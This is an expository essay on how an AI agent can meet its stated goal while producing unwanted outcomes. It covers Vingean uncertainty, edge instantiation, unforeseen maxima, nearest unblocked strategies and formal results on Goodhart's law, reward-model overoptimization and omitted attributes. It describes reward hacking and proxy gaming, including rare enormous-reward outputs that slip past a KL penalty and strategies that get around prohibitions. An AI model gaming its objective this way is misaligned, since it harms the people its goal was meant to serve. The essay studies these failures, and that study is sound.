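# When an AI agent achieves its stated goal and the rest of the outcome is unwanted

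## What can be predicted about an agent more capable than its predictor?

An AI agent can reach the goal its designers set and still produce an outcome they did not want. This possibility matters for AI safety because an observer often has good grounds to predict that a very capable agent will reach its goal, but almost no grounds to predict how. Whether the agent's expected success is good news depends on how the goal relates to everything else people care about, though people tend to assume that it is.

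*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) describes a hypothetical bottle factory that runs automatically to maximize productivity. The owner goes bankrupt with an enormous stock of unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

The factory's control program is an *agent* if it chooses its actions by their expected consequences. This is the first property listed in *Advanced agent properties*, an article on Arbital, a reference site that hosted many of the standard articles on this subject. The *stated goal*, U, is the criterion the agent pursues, here the number of bottles. U also stands for an outcome's score on that criterion. *What people value*, V, is how good an outcome is by the full standards of the people it affects, whether or not anyone has written those standards down. The letters U and V come from Arbital's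 *Missing the weird alternative*. A *proxy* is a measurable criterion that somebody uses in place of V, as the bottle count was here. The *outcome space* is the set of all states of the world that the agent's available plans could bring about. It included the state with the full warehouse and the bankrupt owner from the start.

An *optimizer* is a process that searches many options and selects those that score highest on a criterion. Natural selection is an optimizer whose criterion is successful replication. A ball rolling down a mountain barely counts as one, if at all. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Optimization*, bases the distinction on which way of thinking gives better predictions. Predicting where the ball will stop requires following the slope under it step by step until it falls into a pit. A game against the chess program Stockfish is far easier to predict by starting from the result its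 moves are chosen to achieve. *Optimization pressure* is how strongly a search favours high scores, and Yudkowsky's article gives a way to measure it. If an unguided process would do at least as well with probability p, the result has log₂(1/p) bits of optimization, so a one-in-a-million result has about 19.9 bits.

### Deep Blue

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5 (*Chess and Informatics*, lecture slides). Its programmers could not have named its moves in advance. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* argues that anyone who could name the moves could play them, and so would play at least as well as Deep Blue. The argument applies to any domain too complicated for perfect play. It is named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once submitted a story about greater-than-human intelligence and received a rejection letter saying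 that neither he nor anyone else could write it.

One reader objected, correctly, that a patient person could predict Deep Blue's every move by working through its program with pencil and paper. But that person would be running the program, and the principle concerns prediction without the machine's help.

An ordinary player facing Deep Blue would have known how the game would end, even without being able to predict its moves. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* defines its title term as being unsure of a more capable agent's actions while being confident of the result it will reach. As an observer's estimate of a chess program's strength rises, the observer becomes more confident that it will win and less confident about its next move.

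Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written on AI alignment since the 2000s, described the same situation without computers in *Belief in Intelligence*. A friend drives him to the airport through a city that Yudkowsky does not know. He cannot predict which way the car will turn at any junction, but he expects to reach the airport. He can predict this without knowing the route because he knows that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans competently and knows the city.

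An observer can sometimes infer something about an agent's means without knowing its goal. In Arbital's example, people who found a huge alien machine with superconducting cables could guess that the cables carried electricity efficiently, even if they had no idea what the electricity was for.

### The same odds on every move, a different result

A thought experiment in the same article shows that the confident forecast about the result cannot be just a summary of many unconfident forecasts about moves. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, an observer assigns a probability to every legal option. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its move at random according to those probabilities. For any given position, then, the observer has the same beliefs about both programs' next moves, but still expects Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to play badly.

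Suppose a simplified game lasts forty moves, and at each turn the observer can narrow the choice to two moves that look equally good, though one is sound and the other loses the game. The observer gives each a 50% chance of being played, whichever program is playing. Deep Blue searches deeply enough to tell them apart and plays the sound move all forty times. RandomBlue in effect tosses a coin, so the probability that it finds all forty sound moves is 0.5⁴⁰, or about one in 1.1 trillion. If nothing in one position gives the observer a clue about the next, the observer also assigns every sequence of forty choices the same probability for both programs. But the observer believes that Deep Blue will choose the sound move, whichever it turns out to be, and doesn't believe this about RandomBlue. That belief is about how moves relate to results, which a list of move probabilities doesn't include.

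The gap exists only because the observer cannot calculate far enough. With unlimited computing power, the observer would know which move was sound and assign it 100% probability, making RandomBlue a perfect copy. *Expected Creative Surprises*, an essay by Yudkowsky, used an earlier version of the device with Kasparov in place of Deep Blue. One reader argued that a player able to solve chess would have a random double of equal strength. Other readers objected that a sensible observer gives no probability to moves a champion would never make, so the random player would never make them either. This rules out only the blunders that the observer can recognise. The random player can still make the blunders that the observer mistakes for good moves, which are the only kind in the forty-move game above.

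An observer should also draw different conclusions from a surprising move by each program. Let E(m) be the winning chances that Deep Blue's search computes for a move m. Deep Blue plays z only if E(z) is greater than E(m) for every other legal move m. An observer who expected x and sees z therefore learns that E(z) > E(x). Perhaps x was worse than it looked, but z also had to beat all the other moves, and an unlikely-looking move that does so is probably much better than the observer had understood. The observer should now expect to lose by more. When RandomBlue plays the same z, the observer learns only that the program randomly picked a poor move, and should expect to win sooner. Unpredictability alone is therefore not a sign of ability, since even a weak opponent who moves entirely at random is hard to predict.

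Some readers of *Belief in Intelligence* doubted there was anything to explain. One pointed out that a pinball ends up in the hole at the bottom of the table however it bounces, and asked whether gravity was a genius. Another commenter's reply seems right, and restates the RandomBlue test. One can calculate from the odds of each bounce that the ball will reach the bottom, but one can't calculate the result of Kasparov's game from the odds of each of his moves. A third commenter called the phenomenon ordinary control engineering. If a thermostat is set to 20°C, one can forecast the room's temperature months ahead but not when the heating will run.

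The thermostat objection is sound, and it makes the forecast less mysterious without making it less reliable. The forecast only requires a system that selects its actions for their result and does this well enough. The thermostat is also a simple example of a forecast that covers only the goal, since someone who knows only that the room will stay at 20°C cannot predict the heating bill.

### From a met goal to a good outcome

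On Yudkowsky's account, an observer who predicts that Kasparov will win puts most of the probability on final positions that count as wins for Kasparov and little on draws and losses. The number of winning positions is vast, and the prediction does not favor any of them, so a quick checkmate and an endgame of ninety moves would confirm it equally well. More generally, the observer is confident that the outcome will be one where U is high, but has little idea which one.

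People who take comfort from such a forecast are reasoning, usually without spelling it out, as follows:

1. The agent will achieve U.
2. Outcomes that are high in U are normally high in V.
3. So V will be high.

The considerations about Deep Blue support the claim that the agent will achieve U, but they don't support the claim that U normally accompanies V, which is the weak step. The evidence for that claim comes from outcomes that people have seen or can readily imagine, so "normally" describes only those. The agent selects from its whole outcome space, and a strong search tends to select unusual outcomes. For example, a factory owner may have found for thirty years that months of high output were good months, but in all of those months a manager stopped the line when the warehouse filled up.

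The drive to the airport has the same weakness, though it is harder to see. The forecast of arrival would be just as correct if the driver ran every red light and went the wrong way up a one-way street. The passenger is right not to worry, because he knows that his friend also wants to avoid a crash, a fine and a frightened passenger. That is knowledge about how far the friend shares V, and it played no part in the forecast of arrival.

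The weak step hardly matters in chess. Winning was all that anyone wanted from Deep Blue, so U and V were almost the same on the board, and the program could not affect anything off it. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the example of a novice who cannot imagine what a modern chess program will play but knows that it will not reach out and upset the board. Chess is therefore a good illustration of the claim that the agent will achieve U, but a misleading one of the whole inference.

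### Where the terms come from

Long before AI, people told stories about wishes that were granted exactly as stated, with terrible results. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and it did, including his food. Wiener, the mathematician who wrote *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in organisms and machines, drew on similar stories. In one of them, W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after factory machinery kills his son.

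Wiener had a technical reason for telling such stories in *Science*. By then, checkers programs that learned from their own games could beat the people who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play and instruction, sometimes with tactics nobody had foreseen. He expected the military to use learning machines to decide when to launch a nuclear attack. Such a machine would have to learn from war games, because fighting enough real wars to train it would probably kill everyone. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might find a policy that won on points but sacrificed the country's survival. He concluded that people who cannot interfere with a machine once it has started had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". This warning depends largely on people being unable to interfere, since an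 owner who visits the warehouse every week can tolerate a badly chosen U.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the problem *perverse instantiation*, which means satisfying a goal's criteria in a way that violates the intentions of the people who set the goal. Around the same time, Yudkowsky drew finer distinctions in articles on Arbital that define three more terms.

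An *unforeseen maximum* is an option that scores higher on the stated goal than any option the agent's designers considered. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* describes cases where that option is less good than the ones the designers had in mind. Its example is a 2009 talk in which the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximize the improvement in how well it could compress what it senses, expecting this to motivate science and art. Yudkowsky suggested from the audience that such an AI would do better to build devices that encrypt very regular streams of ones and zeros and later reveal the key. The encrypted data would look random and not compress until the key was revealed, when they would shrink to almost nothing, producing an enormous gain.

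*Edge instantiation* is the tendency for the highest-scoring way to meet a goal to be extreme and atypical. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Edge instantiation*, classed it as a special case of the unforeseen maximum, which he placed under Bostrom's term. An unforeseen maximum is defined by what the designers failed to think of, whereas edge instantiation is a claim about where the maximum will lie among possible outcomes. His standard illustration came from an exchange with Bill Hibbard, who had suggested giving AIs the goal of making people smile. Yudkowsky answered that the most smiles would come from filling the reachable universe with microscopic smiling faces.

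When an option is forbidden, the *nearest unblocked strategy* is the most similar option that still serves the goal and that the prohibition doesn't cover. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* presents this as a foreseeable problem with adding penalties to remove bad behaviour.

Yudkowsky offered edge instantiation as a hypothesis about advanced agents. He listed its assumptions, including that being good at maximizing does not by itself lead a process to what people meant, and that human values are complex. If those values were simple enough to write out in full, designers could make them the stated goal, and the most extreme way of meeting that goal would be what everyone wanted.

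## Why does meeting the goal tell us less when a strong search met it?

Suppose a hospital wants to shorten its waiting times and could adopt any of 100,000 plans (the numbers here are fictional). U measures the average wait of the patients on its list, and shorter waits score higher. Only 2,000 of the plans would bring the wait under the target. Of these, 1,900 are harmless, such as adding evening clinics or having nurses do routine check-ups. Another 90 do familiar kinds of harm, such as sending people home a day too early to free a bed. The remaining 10 turn patients away, so that many sick people never join the list, and these 10 score highest of all. Treating patients faster takes staff, beds and money, which limits how far it can shorten the wait, whereas turning away nearly everyone can bring the wait close to zero.

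A manager who picks at random from the plans that meet the target gets a harmless one 95% of the time, while a manager who picks the plan with the highest score never does. Both hospitals meet the target, so we can't judge whether a plan is harmless from that result without also knowing how hard somebody searched for the plan.

An AI agent's search will usually fall somewhere between these two. Suppose the agent draws N plans at random, putting each back before drawing the next, and adopts the one with the highest score. Each draw has a 0.0001 chance of being one of the 10 plans that turn patients away, and those 10 score higher than all the others. The agent therefore adopts one of the 10 with probability 1 − (1 − 0.0001)ᴺ.

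| Plans compared (N) | Chance that the best one meets the target | Chance that it turns patients away | Chance that it is harmless, given that it meets the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.01% | 95% |
| 100 | 87% | 1% | 94% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 9.5% | 86% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 63% | 35% |
| 100,000 | almost 100% | 99.995% | 0.004% |

(The last column assumes that the 90 plans with familiar harms have the same spread of scores as the 1,900 harmless ones.)

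Searching 100 plans instead of one raises the chance of meeting the target from 2% to 87% and hardly changes the share of harmless plans among the successes. Searching 10,000 instead of 1,000 adds almost no further success, since either search almost always meets the target, but it lowers the chance of a harmless result from 86% to 35%. A hospital group that ran the 100-plan search at twenty sites would have an 82% chance of finding that no site turned patients away. Its managers might reasonably take that as evidence that they could safely run the same agent on a faster computer. On Yudkowsky's measure, it takes only 5.6 bits of optimization to reach a plan that meets the target, but 13.3 bits to reach one of the top 10 plans.

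The example's result depends on the worst plans having the highest scores. If the 10 plans had only just met the target, comparing more plans would have made the hospital safer, because the search would have found higher-scoring plans to choose instead. A strong search is therefore not dangerous by itself, but it makes the outcome depend on V among the very highest-scoring plans, where people have seen few cases or none. The argument still needs some reason to expect those plans to be worse than the ones in the middle.

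### The option that nobody listed

Designers judge a goal by the options they can think of, and the agent may have more. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum* gives a formal account of the mistake that can follow. Let D be the set of plans that the designer considers, and let A be the set that the agent searches, which includes all of D. The designer reasons in two steps:

1. Plan d has the highest expected score, E[U | d], of all the plans in D, so an agent that maximizes U will probably carry out d.
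2. Plan d is also good for people, because E[V | d] is higher than E[V], the value they could otherwise expect.

The designer may be right that d is the highest-scoring plan in D and would do good. But A also contains a plan a, outside D, with E[U | a] > E[U | d], and an agent that maximizes U will carry out a instead. This is a problem if E[V | a] is far below E[V | d]. If a also happens to be good for people, the result is unexpected but welcome.

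In Schmidhuber's compression proposal, d was doing science and making art, and a was Yudkowsky's encryption device. Schmidhuber was right that science produces the reward. But a theory that compresses a lot of experience is hard to find, while the device can produce a new gain in compression each time it releases another key.

Testing may not expose plan a, because a weaker system may be unable to carry it out. Suppose an agent has learned from examples to value human smiles. While it can do little more than talk to people and help them, it gets smiles by making people happy, and the goal seems to its designers to work. *Edge instantiation* describes how such an agent could find new ways to produce smiles as it becomes more capable, even if its goal stays the same. The earlier test results would have been accurate, but only for the options the agent had at the time.

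Designers would make this mistake less often if D were a random sample of A. A hospital manager asked for ways to shorten the queue will think of ones she could propose in a meeting. Turning sick people away never occurs to her, because her sense of what is good filters the options before she compares waiting times. *Unforeseen maximum* suggests that Schmidhuber missed the encryption device for this reason, since it was odd and less attractive to him than art and science. The article supports this psychological claim only with anecdotes. If the claim is right, though, the filter also makes the manager's list poor evidence about the goal. Every plan on her list is decent, so high scores and good outcomes would go together there even if they were opposed in A as a whole.

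According to the same article, some people stay attached to U even after hearing about plan a, because U is a noble goal and they would like it to be all that an AI needs. Scientific understanding is worth having, but that fact concerns plan d and doesn't affect whether A contains something that scores higher.

### Ambiguity and the pull to extremes

Ambiguity is only part of the problem with Hibbard's suggestion that AIs should make people smile. A person's smile, a photograph of one and a smiley sticker all count as smiles if the definition is loose enough. If ambiguity were the whole problem, the agent would in effect pick one of these at random, and Hibbard would sometimes get what he had in mind.

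Yudkowsky's universe of microscopic smiling faces doesn't depend on that kind of bad luck. With a fixed amount of material, halving the diameter of each face allows eight times as many faces, and dividing it by a thousand allows a billion times as many. An agent that maximizes the number of faces will therefore make them as small as it can every time Hibbard runs the experiment. His goal did not mention size, but maximizing the number determines it. In *Edge instantiation*, Yudkowsky credits the general point to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who observed that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push the features left free to extreme values. This often happens because the features compete for the same resources.

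If a designer defines "smile" well enough to rule out 95% of the wrong readings, an agent that picks among the remaining readings at random will go wrong far less often. But an agent that picks the highest-scoring reading will still go wrong if any remaining wrong reading scores higher than the right one, just as the search of the hospital plans went to 10 out of 100,000.

An extreme result need not be a bad one. The vaccine that prevents the most deaths is an extreme among vaccines. Yudkowsky's argument that extreme results will be unwanted relies on the claims that human values are complex and that V is sharply peaked, so that outcomes a little way from the best ones are much worse. *Unforeseen maximum* compares hoping that a simple U will have its maximum at V's peak to hoping that a 1,000-byte program will print the text of *Hamlet*. The comparison is convincing for a goal such as counting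 smiles. It is less convincing for a goal that a system learns from a great many human judgements, because such a goal can be as complicated as V. A learned goal will still contain errors, and the effect of a strong search then depends on what those errors are like.

### What a very high score is evidence of

An option's score, U, is the sum of its true value, V, and an error, X. Anyone who picks an option for its high U is therefore picking partly for high V and partly for high X. Economists call the general concern Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave it its usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Mathematical work over the past few years lets us say when this happens and how severe it is.

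The easiest case to work out is when V and X are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If an option scores t, V and X have the same expected value given that score, because they have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way. Those two expected values add up to t, so E[V | U = t] = t/2. *How much do you believe your results?* (Neyman, 2023) applies this result to randomized trials of charitable programmes. If true quality and luck vary equally, a programme with a measured performance of 4 probably has a true quality of about 2 and got about 2 from luck.

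A score of 4 thus predicts only half as much V as it seems to. But a score of 10 still predicts more V than a score of 4, and a score of 100 predicts even more. If errors were always like this, people would lose something by using a proxy, but they would never lose by searching harder.

The comforting result comes from the thin tails of the normal distribution, which means that probability falls very quickly far from the average. Fewer than 1% of draws at least 4 standard deviations above the mean are also at least 5 above it. A high total is therefore more likely to come from V and X both being high than from one of them being extreme. For example, the combination V = 4 and X = 4 has about nine million times the probability density of V = 0 and X = 8, though both total 8.

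The balance changes for a heavy-tailed distribution, whose tail shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (Thomas and Kwa, 2023) uses a density proportional to exp(−√|x|) as its example. With this density, a total of 100 made of 0 and 100 has about 63 times the density of one made of 50 and 50. A very high score is therefore almost all V or almost all error, depending on which has the heavier tail, and a modest difference is enough. If a given amount of selection moves V only half as far as it moves X, in the limit a huge score is a sign of a huge error. Because the error is independent of V, an observer learns nothing about V from its size.

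The exact conditions are in Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), *Catastrophic Goodhart*. V and X must be independent, and three further conditions must hold:

- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential. This means that if X₁ and X₂ are independent draws of X, the ratio P(X₁ + X₂ > x) / P(X > x) tends to 2 as x grows.
- V's tail is sufficiently lighter than X's. For some p > 1, tᵖ P(V > t) / P(X > t) tends to 0 as t grows.

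Then E[V | U ≥ t] tends to E[V] as t grows, so options with extremely high scores are on average no better than options picked without looking at the score.

The second condition has a factor of 2 because when two errors add up to something enormous, nearly always only one of them is enormous, and it could be either one. Power-law distributions such as the Pareto satisfy this condition, and so does the lognormal. The third condition requires large values of V to be rarer than errors of the same size by more than a factor of t, because a V of size t contributes t times its probability to the average. For instance, if P(X > t) falls like 1/t², the theorem covers a V whose tail falls like 1/t⁴, but not one whose tail falls like 1/t²·⁵.

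The proof splits the possible values of V into four ranges. In the range that matters most, V is moderate. An option with V = v needs an error of at least t − v to reach the threshold, but the error's tail is so flat near t that an error of at least t − v is barely more likely than an error of at least t. Good and bad options in this range therefore pass the threshold about equally often, so selecting the options that pass barely changes V's distribution. The proof shows that the other three ranges contribute too little to change the average.

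Light-tailed errors give the opposite result. If P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) tends to 0, and V has a finite mean and no upper limit, then E[V | U > t] grows without bound. Normal errors and bounded errors both satisfy the condition on X. A strong search can therefore raise expected V without limit under one proxy and not at all under another with the same typical error, because the result depends on errors so rare that ordinary experience might never include one.

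*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) suggests that, with heavy-tailed errors, a proxy whose correlation with V is 0.9 may already do harm when used to select less than the top 49% of options. At a correlation of 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. The paper's corresponding rule for normal errors is far looser, and at a correlation of 0.99 it allows selection down to roughly the best option in 50 billion.

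El-Mhamdi and Hoang's description of heavy-tailed errors as harmful is consistent with Kwa and colleagues' finding that V only returns to its average. At first, selection raises expected V. As the threshold continues to rise, expected V reaches a peak and then falls back to its average. Selecting past the peak therefore gives a lower expected V than stopping there, but no lower than not selecting at all.

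That floor follows from independence. For any fixed error x, the condition U ≥ t means V ≥ t − x, and learning that V exceeds some number can never lower its expected value. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (2023), Thomas and Kwa's follow-up post, gives this argument. One reader of their *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* objected to the word "catastrophic" because ending up where you started is not very bad, and worried that an AI company might take the theorem as permission to proceed at full speed. The reply was that the name alludes to "catastrophic forgetting", the term for a neural network losing one skill while it learns another, and that for a superintelligent agent a random outcome could itself be a global catastrophe. The objection is fair if the options are hospital plans, since most plans picked at random leave most of the hospital alone. It is much weaker if the options are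 all the states of the world that a very powerful agent could bring about, because few of those states would have people living comfortably in them.

### Errors that are largest where outcomes are worst

Independence is hard to believe in most of the cases that worry people. In the hospital, the score is most inflated for plans that turn patients away, and it is inflated because of the harm they do. Another reader of the 2023 post pointed out that a smile on a human-looking face is ordinarily good evidence of a happy human, but is no evidence in a world with many more replicas of faces than real people. Thomas and Kwa had themselves listed independence among the assumptions that fail in real life. They noted that ambitious plans tend to have larger effects and to be harder to evaluate, although some very good plans are easier to evaluate, such as a plan that comes with a formal proof anyone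 can check.

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption. It first considers the case where V and X are jointly normal, with variances a and b and covariance c. When a is greater than b, the expected V of options scoring above a high threshold t is approximately t(a + c)/(a + b + 2c), which keeps growing with t. Setting a = b = 1 and c = 0 in the formula gives t/2 again. If the errors vary more than V and are strongly negatively correlated with it, a + c can be negative, and a higher score then predicts a lower V. But in the jointly normal case, ordinary outcomes are a fair guide to extreme ones, so U and V would be opposed among ordinary outcomes too, and nobody would have chosen U as a proxy.

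The result is worse in their other case, where V cannot be less than 0 and a very large error becomes more likely as V gets lower. The error is heavy-tailed, and b is now a shape parameter rather than a variance, with a larger b meaning a lighter tail. Expected V falls in proportion to 1/tᵇ⁻¹, so when b is 3, raising the threshold t tenfold makes expected V a hundred times smaller. Expected V approaches 0, the worst possible value, instead of levelling off at the average. Lighter tails make it fall faster, so making errors light-tailed is not a safe rule when errors depend on outcomes.

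Checking the errors at every level of V may not help either. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe a case in which the error has mean zero and the same small variance at every level of V, yet expected V goes to minus infinity as selection on U gets stronger. The levels differ only in how the variance is made up. Where V is low, the variance comes from rare, enormous errors, and a strong search selects the outcomes that have them.

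Kwa and colleagues give a simpler example with normal errors. Let V be standard normal. If the error is independent, with a standard deviation of 2, expected V rises without limit as the score rises. Now remove the error completely except where V lies between −1 and 1. The proxy has become more accurate, and it is perfect for all the best options, but nearly all very high scores now come from mediocre options with lucky errors. Expected V can no longer rise without limit. (The paper gives its limit as 0. The calculation seems to give 1, the top of the band with errors, but in either case a stronger search stops paying.)

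Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in the scores of two reward models, which are networks that developers train on human judgements to score a language model's answers. Both were small by current standards. One had 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling 7B-alpha, had 7 billion. On 16,000 passages written by a chat model, Starling's scores were roughly normally distributed. An automated search for strings that Starling would score very highly raised the score only from a base level of 0.33 to about 2.2. The results for purely random strings were harder to interpret, but on the whole the evidence pointed to light tails. This evidence is indirect because the test measured the scores, U, whose distribution only suggests how the error is distributed.

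If a reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of the answers' true quality, harder optimization should keep improving the answers. But Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found in 2023 that, past a certain point, more optimization against a reward model made the answers worse by the standard the model was meant to approximate. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors aren't independent, and that high-error answers tend to have features people dislike. They allow that a better search might still find heavy-tailed errors, or that the reward models in the earlier experiment had them.

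Heavy tails would also weaken a common precaution. When developers train a language model against a reward model, they usually penalize it for moving away from its original behaviour, measuring the distance by KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that if rewards under the original behaviour are heavy-tailed, some ways of behaving have an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small distance. They do this by very rarely producing something with an enormous reward. An answer worth a million points, given once in 10,000 times, adds 100 points to the average, and someone who sampled a few hundred answers would probably notice nothing.

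### How accurate would the goal have to be?

Designers might avoid this problem by making U agree with V almost everywhere. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies how much agreement would be enough. In its model, researchers train an agent until its goal U passes a test of similarity to V, then let it optimize the world. The paper calls U *catastrophic* if expected V falls to its lowest possible value as the agent's optimizing power grows without limit. This must hold for every starting distribution over states and every optimization method that eventually concentrates probability on the highest values of U.

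The first case has a finite number of states, n, and U and V each score every state from 0 to 1. The test requires U and V to differ in no more than a fraction β of the states. When V isn't the same everywhere and is always below 1, a catastrophic U can pass the test if and only if β is at least 1/n. To construct such a U, we can copy V and change the worst state's score to 1. The copy differs from V only in that state, which is now the copy's unique maximum. If β is smaller than 1/n, the test allows no differences, so only V itself can pass.

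In their example, an agent controls two railway switches, each of which can send a train straight or make it turn. People want both trains to go straight. If only one train turns, there is a delay, and if both turn, they crash.

| What the trains do | V | A catastrophic U |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

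U and V agree on three of the four states and rank those three in the same order. One optimizer that Cross and colleagues describe multiplies each state's probability by e to the power kU, where k is the optimizing power, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If all four states start out equally likely, expected V is 0.5 when k is 0, 0.26 when k is 10, and 0.006 when k is 50, by which point the chance of a crash is above 99%. With 20 switches there would be more than a million states, and an error in U about just one of them would still be enough to produce this result.

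The result is milder if V gives some states a perfect 1. Because the scale stops at 1, a bad state with an inflated score can only tie with them, so a catastrophic U must also score every perfect state below 1. As long as V takes at least three different values, a catastrophic U can pass if and only if β is at least (m + 1)/n, where m is the number of perfect states. If people regarded 20 states out of 100 as perfect, a catastrophic U would have to be wrong about at least 21 states. But a U that isn't catastrophic can still leave people with much less than the best.

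The theorem also has a continuous version, so a goal can be right about nearly everything and still badly wrong about something in between, even if real values are smoother than a table of separate states. In this version, the states are points in an n-dimensional box, which could represent the positions of a fixed number of atoms. U and V are continuous functions that each reach both 0 and 1. U passes the test if it differs from V by more than α with probability less than β at a point drawn from some probability density. Cross and colleagues prove that for every such V, and for every α and β between 0 and 1, some catastrophic U passes.

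They build U by adding a spike to V. At a point where V is 0, U rises to 1, then returns to V a very short distance away. U is still continuous, and the spike can be thin enough for the test to miss it almost every time. U also needs some smaller adjustments so that the good states, where V reaches 1, don't tie with the spike. Optimizing U hard enough then brings about the worst possible state. Researchers could rule out this particular U if they knew where the worst state was and tested only there, but a spike right beside it would do nearly as much damage.

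The theorems establish that harmful proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues add that this doesn't make them likely. They call their spiked function "not particularly natural" and expect that most natural proxies which pass a strict test would serve people well. The theorems also concern the limit of unlimited optimizing power, and a weaker search may miss the spike. If a spike covers a fraction w of the box, the best of N random draws lands on it with probability at most 1 − (1 − w)ᴺ, the same formula as in the hospital example. For a spike covering a trillionth of the box, 10,000 draws have about one chance in a hundred million. An agent that could work out where the spike was could find it without relying on chance, but a weak search would probably miss it for a very long time.

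To say how likely a catastrophic U is, we would need to know which goals training tends to produce. Cross and colleagues mention evidence that machine learning favours simple functions, but this doesn't settle whether training avoids isolated spikes. They point out that how simple a function is depends on the language used to describe it, and nobody has shown which language captures the kind of simplicity that training favours. A simple goal can also lead to bad outcomes without any spike. The hospital's 10 worst plans came out on top because they were ranked by the average wait of the patients on the list, which is much simpler to learn than good medicine.

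## What happens to the things the goal does not mention?

The hospital's goal covered the average wait of patients on its list. It did not mention clean wards, the training of junior doctors or sick people who never reached the list, though people care about all three. A *side effect* is a change that an agent causes in something its goal does not mention. If side effects were random, they might help people about as often as they hurt them.

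Stuart Russell gives a reason to expect worse outcomes for the things a goal does not mention. When a system optimizes a function of n variables but its objective depends on only k of them, he writes, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, they may find the solution highly undesirable. He calls this the old story of the genie in the lamp: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." Russell made these remarks in an online discussion on the website Edge, and the philosopher Sven Neth quotes them in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026).

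The usual cause is that the things the goal mentions and the things it omits draw on the same limited resource. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 staff hours a week and uses 100 of them for cleaning. Moving one hour from cleaning to appointments shortens the wait slightly, and the lost cleaning doesn't lower U because U doesn't count clean wards. The same is true of every hour up to the hundredth. A human manager would stop once the wards became dirty, but an agent that maximizes U has no preference about dirt, so it has no reason to stop until there are no cleaning hours left.

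Russell's word "often" matters because some variables the goal omits are not pushed to extremes. The colour of the walls takes no staff time, so the agent gains nothing by changing it. Other variables help the goal. If dirty wards cause infections that keep patients in bed longer, cleaning shortens the wait, so the agent will keep some of it. But it will keep only as much as helps shorten the wait, which may be less than the patients want.

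### A world with a budget

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) turns this reasoning into theorems. It describes a state of the world by L numbers, called *attributes*, each measuring something people care about. V is continuous and rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same.

A state s is possible only if every attribute is at or above its minimum value and C(s) ≤ 0, where C is a continuous function that rises with every attribute. Once C(s) reaches 0, raising one attribute requires lowering another.

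The agent's goal, U, depends on only some of the L attributes and rises with each of those. Designers leave out the rest because they cannot list or measure everything that matters, much as the parties to a contract cannot write a clause for every possible event. The model assumes nothing about how the agent moves the world through possible states, except that U eventually approaches its highest possible value (or grows forever, if it has no highest value).

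Their first theorem is that if the world settles at some state, every unmentioned attribute is at its floor there. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that the world has settled at a state where some unmentioned attribute is still above its floor.
2. Lower that attribute a little. This frees some of the budget and leaves U unchanged.
3. Spend the freed budget on an attribute that U does mention. U is now higher than it was.
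4. The agent had therefore not yet maximized U, so the world could not have settled at that state.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call the result unsurprising and point out that the final state may not be bad. If people cared very little about the unmentioned attributes, it could be worth reducing them to get more of the others.

### A recommender that gets better and then worse

Their main example is a system that chooses which posts or videos to show people. The designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue (A), the quality of people's engagement (B), the diversity of the content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). V is A + B + C + D. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents people's limited attention and the limited space on the screen. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard.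 The designers settle for U = A + B.

Suppose, using fictional numbers, that the system starts at (2, 2, 6, 6) and no attribute can fall below 0. A simple chronological feed might start this way, with diverse content and a healthy community but little revenue. Suppose also that the agent always keeps A equal to B and C equal to D.

| A and B (each) | C and D (each) | U | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
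| 3.74 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The squares of the starting values add up to 80, which leaves room in the budget for the agent to raise revenue and engagement at first without lowering diversity or well-being. Once it has used up that room, it has to trade diversity and well-being for further gains. The early trades increase V, which peaks at 20. By (7, 7, 1, 1), V is back where it started, and raising A and B by another 0.01 each lowers C and D by about 0.07 each. The last step in the table raises U by 1% and lowers V by 12%.

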